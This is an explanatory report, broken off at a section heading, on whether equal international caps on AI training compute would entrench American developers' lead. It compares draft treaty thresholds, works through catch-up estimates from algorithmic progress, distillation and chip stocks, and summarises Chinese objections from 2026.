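# Equity objections to AI compute caps that bind followers as tightly as leaders

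## What is a compute cap, and whom would it bind?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI model. Researchers have drafted treaties that would set one limit for every country. The objection is that American companies trained their strongest models before any limit existed, so an equal limit could keep everyone else behind them. China, middle powers such as France and India, and developing countries have each raised a version of this objection or have reason to.

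No binding international cap exists, and the drafts come from research institutes and advocates, not governments. Their details still matter to the equity objection because the strictest proposed cap is a thousand times lower than the loosest. A country that the strictest cap would stop immediately might not reach the loosest for years.

### Why drafters count operations

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Totals are written as powers of ten, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP uses a hundred times as much arithmetic as a run of 10^22. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures the speed of a chip or data center. A cap on FLOP limits the total arithmetic in a training run, however fast the hardware performs it.

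The most detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. As a yardstick they use the H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need roughly a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. A hundred thousand of them would finish 10^24 in under three hours, and 10^27 in just under four months. (Real runs get perhaps half the rated speed out of the chips, so the times roughly double.)

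The drafters worry about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit that directly. But nobody can predict a model's capabilities with confidence before training, and after training a dangerous model would already exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests of finished models look for the dangers that testers have thought of and miss the others. FLOP is easier to limit because a developer can estimate the total before a run starts, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the chips on site. Large runs also need thousands of specialized chips from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of enforcement schemes, points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only the Dutch company ASML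 builds the most advanced machines for printing them.

FLOP is a proxy for danger that becomes less accurate over time. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better training methods and data have cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. This algorithmic progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of about 7.2 by itself. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models every year unless someone lowered it or stopped the algorithmic research. The MIRI draft provides for both lowering the cap and stopping the research.

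### What the drafts would limit

Scher and colleagues would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to open its code and data to the treaty's technical staff, then wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download, and see no way to recall them. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

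The rule on chips would apply to more people than the rule on training. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every linked set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Owners would need approval to move such chips, even within a country. States that stayed out of the treaty would face export controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them. The draft would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

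An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and could amend the treaty by agreement between its members, each of which would hold a veto. Other parties could recommend amendments, which the Council would have to consider but would not have to adopt. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of where AI power lies, and they leave room for the Council to grow. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Followers, meaning states whose developers are behind the strongest existing models, could find these terms harder to accept than the 10^24 limit itself.

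The drafters do not expect governments to sign soon, and an appendix sketches a hypothetical route in five stages. First, the United States and China issue a joint declaration and begin some shared tracking of chips. Second, they set up secure channels, notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, while other countries start to disclose their large data centers voluntarily. The two governments negotiate the ban on large runs and test ways of checking it only in the third stage. The formal treaty is the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world uses the time gained to work out how to build superintelligence safely. The United States and China would thus settle the limits before most other states faced them.

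Other drafts define the ban differently. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, but would forbid possessing and using systems above it as well as developing them, so existing models would not be exempt. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the ban at 10^25. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and a later plan by Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025), set it at 10^27 and require licenses from 10^25 upward. Both also limit the speed of a data center, and Koopmanschap and Barten list this limit beside the other thresholds. The H100 figures in the table are conversions at the chip's rated speed.

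| Draft | Ban on runs above | Oversight or license above | Rule for chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Owners' large clusters reported |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Declared site above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
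| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have stopped both models, while a ban at 10^25 would have allowed them. Under a ban at 10^27, a developer working at the scale of DeepSeek-V3 could make its training runs more than 300 times larger before reaching the limit.

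Each of these drafts has a uniform cap, the same for every country and developer. A uniform cap that changes over time is a ratcheting cap. In Miotti's 2023 draft, the limit starts at 10^24 FLOP and the parties review it at least once a year. Miotti expects them to lower it as algorithms improve. The limit could also loosen, since the agency Miotti proposes may lift the ban if it finds compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely. A differentiated allowance would be looser for some states than for others. A hypothetical treaty might hold American developers to 10^25 FLOP and let Indian ones go to 10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten record one figure per draft, with no split between countries.

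### Who stands where in late 2026

The strongest existing AI models, whose capability level is called the frontier, are American. If a cap took effect now, the United States would be the leader and China the nearest follower, some months behind.

How close followers are to the leaders depends on the measure. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written on December 1 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) gave no figure for the American lead but said it is nowhere near as long as the many years of slowdown that safe development would require.

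The distribution of chips looks different. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million of them, or about one in eighteen, to China.

Gaps of six months and one chip in eighteen can both be right. The first sounds much smaller than the second partly because they are measured in different units. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the FLOP used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this means that effective compute at the frontier grows 12- to 15-fold a year. A developer six months behind would then have a bit more than a quarter of the leader's effective compute, which is a large deficit.

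The rest comes from what each measure includes. The chip count includes hardware that serves customers or is scattered among many owners, while a competitive model requires only one company with enough chips for one big run. A count by owner also leaves out chips that a Chinese company rents from someone else, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The six-month figure is incomplete too, since outsiders can compare only the models that companies show them. The lag between models is the better guide to what each side would hold on the first day of a cap, and the chip share is the better guide to how fast each could move if the cap ended.

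Other countries are further behind. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest country would need a couple of years to reach the frontier. A few middle powers have serious developers, such as Mistral in France, but most states have none. The world had at most about 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and has more than 190 states, so even if every one of those models had come from a different country, about 90 states would not have produced one.

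In such states, a ban at 10^24 would forbid something nobody is doing. The other terms of the MIRI draft would affect them sooner. A university in Nairobi that bought half a million dollars' worth of chips would be near the limit for an undeclared site, and it would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a modest-sized model.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Until this year the case for limits came mostly from outside the large companies. In July 2026 AI employees published a letter, and in September their employers joined them. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so work on preventing harm can keep up. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the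 four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, attributed the calls to a wish to keep market dominance.

A slower pace of AI development can take many forms short of a treaty cap. The companies' proposals rely on cooperation among rivals and some government regulation. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report by Huamani and Chan (2026), lists competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Donald Trump among the obstacles. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

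The US government gives much the same reason for refusing limits. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By October, he was criticizing AI "alarmism" but granted that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

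The United States and China are cooperating on AI safety, but only to a limited extent. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the terms of a wider dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI. The two governments are to exchange methods for testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

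At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The alert channel belongs to the second of the MIRI drafters' five stages. The announced terms do not include the rest of that stage, which would be the exchange of confidential reports and advance notice of training runs.

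The idea of a global authority for AI predates this year's calls for one. Miotti records that by 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had expressed support for an international AI organization similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Lifland wants the United States to move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. He would then have it try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and he names the MIRI draft as one of two models for the deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

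## Does an equal cap keep the leaders in front?

The claim that an equal cap would keep today's leaders ahead rests on the fact that a cap limits what developers may train next but lets them keep what they already have. When the cap takes effect, a leader could hold four things that a follower lacks: models trained before the limit, more chips to run them on, unpublished training methods, and paying customers. Some of these advantages would shrink under a cap and others could grow. Much depends on how negotiators write a few treaty clauses, above all on whether research into better methods stays legal.

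### The models from before the cap

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues grandfathers existing AI models, letting those who already have them keep them while forbidding others to acquire them.

An illustrative example shows how long this exemption could keep a leader ahead. Suppose a leader keeps a model that it trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while no new run anywhere may exceed 10^25 FLOP, one-fiftieth as much. Suppose also that both sides have equally good methods, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A run at the cap is then equivalent to one of 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 9 × 10^25 after two. A follower matches the old model after t years, where 3^t = 50, so t = ln 50 / ln 3, or about 3.6 years.

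The leader's new runs fall under the same limit, so its old model remains its best for the whole 3.6 years. In this simple version, the two sides end up level.

Two kinds of clause would stop followers from catching up. If methods improve threefold each year and regulators cut the cap threefold each year, from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 and then 1.1 × 10^24, a run at the cap always produces the same capability and the 50-fold gap never closes. An effective ban on research has the same result, because methods stop improving. A slower cut only delays the follower. If methods improve by a factor a each year and the cap falls by a factor r, the gap closes in ln 50 / (ln a − ln r) years. With threefold progress and a cap that halves every year, that is more than nine and a half years.

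The MIRI draft has both clauses, and its cap of 10^24 would make the gap in the example 500-fold. The head of its technical body could change the cap immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China confirmed it. Any treaty that tries to hold capability constant needs similar powers, so better drafting would not remove this form of lock-in.

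The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models helps the follower. Without it, the leader could improve its old model with another 10^25 FLOP of training, while the follower would have to train a model from scratch under the same cap.

### How fast methods improve

The figure of 3.6 years depends on the threefold rate, which comes from older data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) traces the rate to a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The study covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It therefore missed most of the gains from later stages, where developers now teach models to reason through a problem before answering. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*,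 a post from February 2026, lists two similar estimates, including a guess by Amodei in 2025 of about fourfold a year.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall at all to 50-fold. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, they had to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. They could use only 12 models for this, all from Meta's Llama series. Lead author Anson Ho later gave a best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He attributes much of the gain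 to better training data.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI itself. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from late 2025, distinguishes the speed at which the frontier advances from the speed at which others reach an existing capability, which is the relevant one for a follower. For each level of capability, the post measures how fast the least compute used to reach it has fallen. One way of averaging the results gives 16-fold a year and another about 60-fold, and the author settles on 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold. A critic replied that the method could not be reliable because the rates for single capability levels ran from almost nothing to more than 19,000-fold. The author granted that the exact number was shaky, but both agreed that threefold is too low for catching up.

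Followers under a cap may also progress more slowly than any of these figures suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time to measure what each contributed. Together, the improvements raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 10, whereas earlier work had estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023. They estimate that most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more as runs get larger. Some of the apparent progress was therefore the effect of larger runs, and a cap would end that part.

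Ho converts their result to about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure is an extrapolation across five powers of ten. It also leaves out most of the gains from better data.

| Basis of the rate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Time to close a 50-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as converted by Ho | 2.2-fold | 4.9 years |
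| *Efficiency vs Capability* | 2.7-fold | 4.0 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.7 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 20-fold | 1.3 years |

A cap could also slow the discovery of new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. The effect would depend on the level of the cap. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a cap at 10^25 would still allow experiments about half that size, while a cap at 10^24 would limit them to about a twentieth.

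One real pair of models resembles the example. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, Elon Musk's xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, against 147 for Grok 4. So a follower matched Grok 4's score in less than seven months with about 1/86 of the compute, in a training run that a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have permitted.

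The pair makes the follower look better than it should, because Grok 4 seems to have used its compute inefficiently. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, used perhaps an eighth of the compute, and scored 150. Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of GPT-5's compute and scored two points lower, within the index's margin of error. That reduction in compute is still far faster than threefold a year. If research stayed legal, a follower with a capable developer would more likely need one to three years than the 3.6 years in the example.

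### Copying and distillation

Moonshot used some methods that others had invented, and followers under a cap could do the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete. Knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs or when outsiders work out a method from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own reasoning models within months.

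A more direct route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on a mathematics competition where R1 had scored 80 percent, and a student with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Distillation also does little to help a student surpass its teacher, which still requires large-scale trial-and-error training.

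In the worked example, a fivefold saving from distillation would cut the gap from 50-fold to tenfold, and a follower could close the remaining gap in about 2.1 years at the threefold rate. Applying the same saving alongside the 20-fold rate would count it twice, because that rate already includes distilled models.

Chinese developers use distillation widely. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, partly to make up for restrictions on chips. The leader can try to stop this by restricting access to its best models or keeping them private. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, and lists a crackdown on distillation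 among the pressures. A cap would give followers years to learn from a leader's old model, but it would also give the leader a stronger reason to restrict access to that model, because the leader could not easily train a better one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to withhold. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If a cap with grandfathering took effect now, a country with no AI developer could download a model about four months behind the frontier and keep it, provided it had chips to run it on. Countries would then differ much less in the models they can use than in the models they can make. But users would not learn how to train a successor by downloading the model, and the MIRI draft's limit on further training would restrict how far they could adapt it.

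### The larger stock of chips

A cap on the size of a training run does not limit the number of runs. An H100 that runs at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a leader with 100,000 of these chips could complete a full-size run in about three days, while a follower with 5,000 would need 58 days. In one year the leader could train about 126 models of that size, and the follower six. A limit on the speed of each data center, which some drafts add, would make little difference, since a country can have many data centers.

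More attempts are valuable because results vary so much. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After they accounted for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If trial and error explains even part of this difference, 126 attempts a year are a large advantage over six. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, already use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

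The stock of chips matters most when a cap rises, because the state with more chips reaches the new limit first, even though the same limit applies to everyone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the parties to relax a treaty in gradual steps as conditions for safety are met. Suppose they raise the cap from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The leader, with 100,000 chips, finishes its first run at the new limit in about 29 days. The follower, with 5,000 chips, needs about 19 months, though in six months it could complete a smaller run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the new limit.

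How much the leader gains depends on when the cap is raised. A run of 10^26 FLOP is only a fifth of the compute the leader used for its old model, so it would produce a weaker model until methods have improved fivefold. That takes about 18 months at a threefold improvement per year. If the cap were raised after that, the leader would have a new best model more than a year before the follower could train one as good.

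Advance notice could remove most of this head start, if the follower can buy chips. Finke cites Epoch AI's figures that the fastest large data center to date took about four months to build and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12. A follower with money and suppliers that learned of the increase a year ahead could be ready when the cap rose. Smaller increases would also help. If the cap only doubled, to 2 × 10^25, the follower's existing 5,000 chips could reach it in less than four months.

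The MIRI draft would make it easier for a follower to buy AI chips than the machines that make them. It presumes approval for chip sales between parties, but sales of the machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. The two countries could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to the replacement of old ones plus modest growth, so that no country could stockpile them for a sudden breakout. If the replacements went mainly to existing owners, each country's share of the world's chips would hardly change while the treaty lasted.

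Some proposals deliberately preserve the current ranking of states, at least against those outside the treaty. Finke recommends that a party leaving the treaty give four months' notice, a period he intends to be short enough that if a lagging outsider acquires enough chips to train at the limit, the signatories can withdraw and stay ahead of it.

### Unpublished methods

Methods would matter more under an equal cap than they do now. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to the amount of training compute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a dominant position without better access to compute. An equal cap would remove that difference between new models, and the remaining differences would come from data, technique and skill.

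Developers can differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. The study estimates that DeepSeek used it about twice as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. The data end in March 2025 and the biggest advantages may belong to companies that specialize in small models, so the exact figures are weak evidence of who is ahead today. But they cast doubt on the worked example's assumption that both sides start with equally efficient methods. A leader whose unpublished methods are twice as efficient as the follower's would beat its own old model about seven and a half months before the follower matched that model.

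An equal cap might narrow the gap between leader and follower only temporarily, because the leader could discover new methods faster, with more chips for experiments and better models to help with the research. Suppose the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and the follower's threefold. The leader's best model does not improve for 2.2 years, until its new runs overtake the old model, and by then the follower has reduced the gap from 50-fold to less than fivefold. The gap then doubles every year and is back at 50-fold five and a half years after the cap begins.

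Whether AI models speed up their developers' research this much is uncertain. In April, *Keeping up with the GPTs* called the gains perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that collects the group's findings, shows signs of that change. In spring 2025, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would normally take very high effort on about 2 percent of their working days. A year later, they did so on about 8 percent. A cap on training would not restrict this advantage, because using an existing model for research is not a training run.

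Inspection, by contrast, works against the leaders. Under the MIRI draft, runs that need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors may use only techniques from an approved list. An American company that wanted to use a secret method would have to show it to the treaty's staff for approval. Scher and colleagues count the possible leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. A leak would benefit followers, though the staff would have a duty to protect what they saw. China would also be better placed to learn something than a country with no inspectors of its own.

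### Customers and revenue

Under an equal cap, a leader would keep earning revenue from its old models and could spend that money on chips, staff and data. The cap might even raise its profits. Epoch AI names research as the main reason AI companies still lose money, and a leader with less to gain from giant training runs could spend less on them. It could use the savings to buy chips before the next increase in the cap.

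Customers are less loyal than that argument requires. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that more companies are turning to open-weight models because the leading ones cost too much. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.

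At present, a leader can respond to rivals catching up by releasing a better model. Under a cap, it would sell the same top model for years, and its prices would come under pressure as rivals got closer. It could still charge a premium for the hardest work until someone matched the model. Its revenue advantage would therefore last about as long as its technical lead, though it would keep whatever it had bought with the money in the meantime.

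### How a cap could help followers

Followers would do better to compare a capped world with an uncapped one than with the equal world that the lock-in argument uses as its baseline. At the fivefold yearly growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest training runs, the leader's largest run would grow about 300-fold from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the 3.6 years that the follower needs in the example. Followers would train larger models too, but they would have to match that pace just to avoid falling further behind.

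It is doubtful that followers could catch up even without a cap. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China lacks chips and the United States is building data centers on an enormous scale. It quotes Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, who said the gap may be widening. Other evidence suggests that China could catch up. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Axios notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on key tests.

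An equal cap can also affect leaders more than followers. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several models from 2025 and early 2026. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24. A ban above 10^25 would have stopped the three American runs and permitted the three Chinese ones. It would also have stopped Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, if the speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 is right. Companies have not published figures for most newer models, so the pattern may have changed since.

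The level of the cap matters a great deal. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped all six. Chinese developers would then have to improve their methods almost sixfold before a new run could beat Kimi K2.5, which would take about a year and seven months if methods improve threefold a year.

Scher and colleagues, who propose the strictest cap, write that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and list this among its downsides. This makes more sense as a statement about the future than about the current lead, because if their research ban worked, no follower could catch up with existing American models by training new ones. The United States would give up the chance to turn a lead of some months into a much larger one by building superintelligence first. China would still be behind in models, but it would no longer risk falling so far behind that it could never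 recover. For a government that fears that outcome, a frozen gap of seven months could be worth accepting.

### When the gap would last

A uniform cap locks in the gap when the leader may keep using its old models and regulators either lower the cap as fast as methods improve or ban research into better methods. The MIRI draft would do this if its clauses worked as intended. Miotti's 2023 draft doesn't exempt old models, so the 50-fold gap in the example would disappear on the first day, although the leader would still have more chips and perhaps better methods. The exemption is hard to remove for models that people have already downloaded, but whether to exempt a model that exists only on its developer's servers is a political choice.

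The gap between leaders and followers narrows when the cap stays fixed, research remains legal, and the cap is above the compute followers use for training today but below what leaders use. A cap of 10^25 FLOP came close to meeting the last condition for China at the start of 2026. The gap is likely to keep narrowing only if followers can learn the leaders' methods nearly as fast as the leaders discover them, and can buy chips before each increase in the cap.

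A high cap may change nothing for years. Under a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, the leader in the example could still double its largest run. The follower's 5,000 chips would take almost 16 years to reach the limit, so a lack of chips would limit it long before the treaty did.

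## What does China object to?

The Chinese government does not seem to have published a position on a numerical compute cap. In 2026, Chinese officials complained about American control of chip exports and American companies' calls to slow AI development. Commentators in both countries often conflate these complaints with an objection to caps themselves. The difference matters because a treaty could remove one grievance and leave another in place. If both countries accepted a limit of 10^25 FLOP while Washington kept its chip controls, China would have the same cap as the United States but far fewer chips to use under it.

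The speakers also differ in authority. Some are officials, some write for state media, and others are scholars who may be close to policymakers but do not make policy.

| Speaker | Standing | Date in 2026 | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | State | July 17 | Domination by one country |
| Delegation to the UN | State | July | Technological monopolies |
| Yuyuantantian | State media | August 30 | Unequal rules for companies |
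| Liao Fan | Scholar, in a state newspaper | September 9 | Early advantages that shut others out |
| Guo Jiakun | State (Foreign Ministry) | September 14 | Fear-mongering and confrontation |
| Experts in the Global Times | Two trade scholars and an industry analyst, in state media | September 16 | American companies want only others to slow |
| Xie Feng | State (ambassador in Washington) | September 30 | An "iron curtain" around AI |
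| Gao Wen | Scientist and government adviser | December 2 | Restrictions that hold back development |

A scholar's article in a state newspaper probably expresses a view the authorities find acceptable, but it is weaker evidence of policy than a statement from the Foreign Ministry.

### Chip controls as a limit on one country

China's complaint about chips predates the debate over slowing down AI. At the first US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials protested against "restrictions and pressure", according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China*.

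In Guancha.cn's August interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a scholar of American policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, described how those restrictions grew. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies, especially Huawei. In 2022 the Biden administration introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. In Cai's reading, officials had shifted their focus from who might obtain a given technology to what determines the upper limit of China's capability.

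If Cai is right, Washington has spent four years trying to limit China's compute without limiting that of its own companies. Export controls reduce the chips a country can buy, whereas a cap restricts what anyone may do with them. A Chinese negotiator could still see a uniform cap as a second limit on top of the first.

Xi put the complaint in more general terms at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). He warned that leaving poorer nations behind could harden the technology gap into "new historical injustices". That warning was about harm to developing countries, not to China, which Xi presented as their patron. On China's own behalf, he complained that some governments were "overstretching" the idea of national security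 and placing their own security above that of others, according to ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

The position paper that China's delegation gave to a UN meeting on digital security later that month is more specific. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), a Global Times article, summarizes the delegation's demands. Every country should be free to choose its own path of AI development and its own suppliers, nobody should have to take sides, and no country should build technological monopolies or exclusive arrangements. The delegation also asked for a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models. Beijing therefore accepts at least some common rules for models, as long as Washington does not set them.

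Tao and Sun also cite a US action that helps explain the complaint. On June 12 the US administration moved to block people living outside the country from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company abruptly suspended access worldwide. Under a cap that exempts old models, followers would depend on the leader's models for years, both to use them and to study how they work, and the June episode showed that a government can cut off that access very quickly.

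Of the Chinese speakers, Liao Fan comes closest to the lock-in argument. Liao directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and published his article in the state-run Guangming Daily. According to ChinaTechNews's summary, *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), he argues that a few rich countries and large platforms had an early advantage in algorithms, computing power and data. They use it to export their technology, set the standards and keep the profits, which pay for the next round. Developing countries, in his account, supply data and receive little in return.

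Liao blames the market and the American-led blocs in chips and models, and he does not discuss a cap. He wants governments to consider a mechanism, inspired by nuclear non-proliferation, for monitoring AI misuse and sharing information about it. This is milder than the nuclear-style UN controls in the summary's headline, which attributes the demand to "Beijing" although Liao is a scholar.

Chinese commentators disagree about how much the chip controls hurt. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among them that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Cai is more cautious, saying that the controls failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier but that pressure does not automatically produce progress. She says it could entrench the gap if companies respond by duplicating one another's work.

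### A pause proposed by the leader

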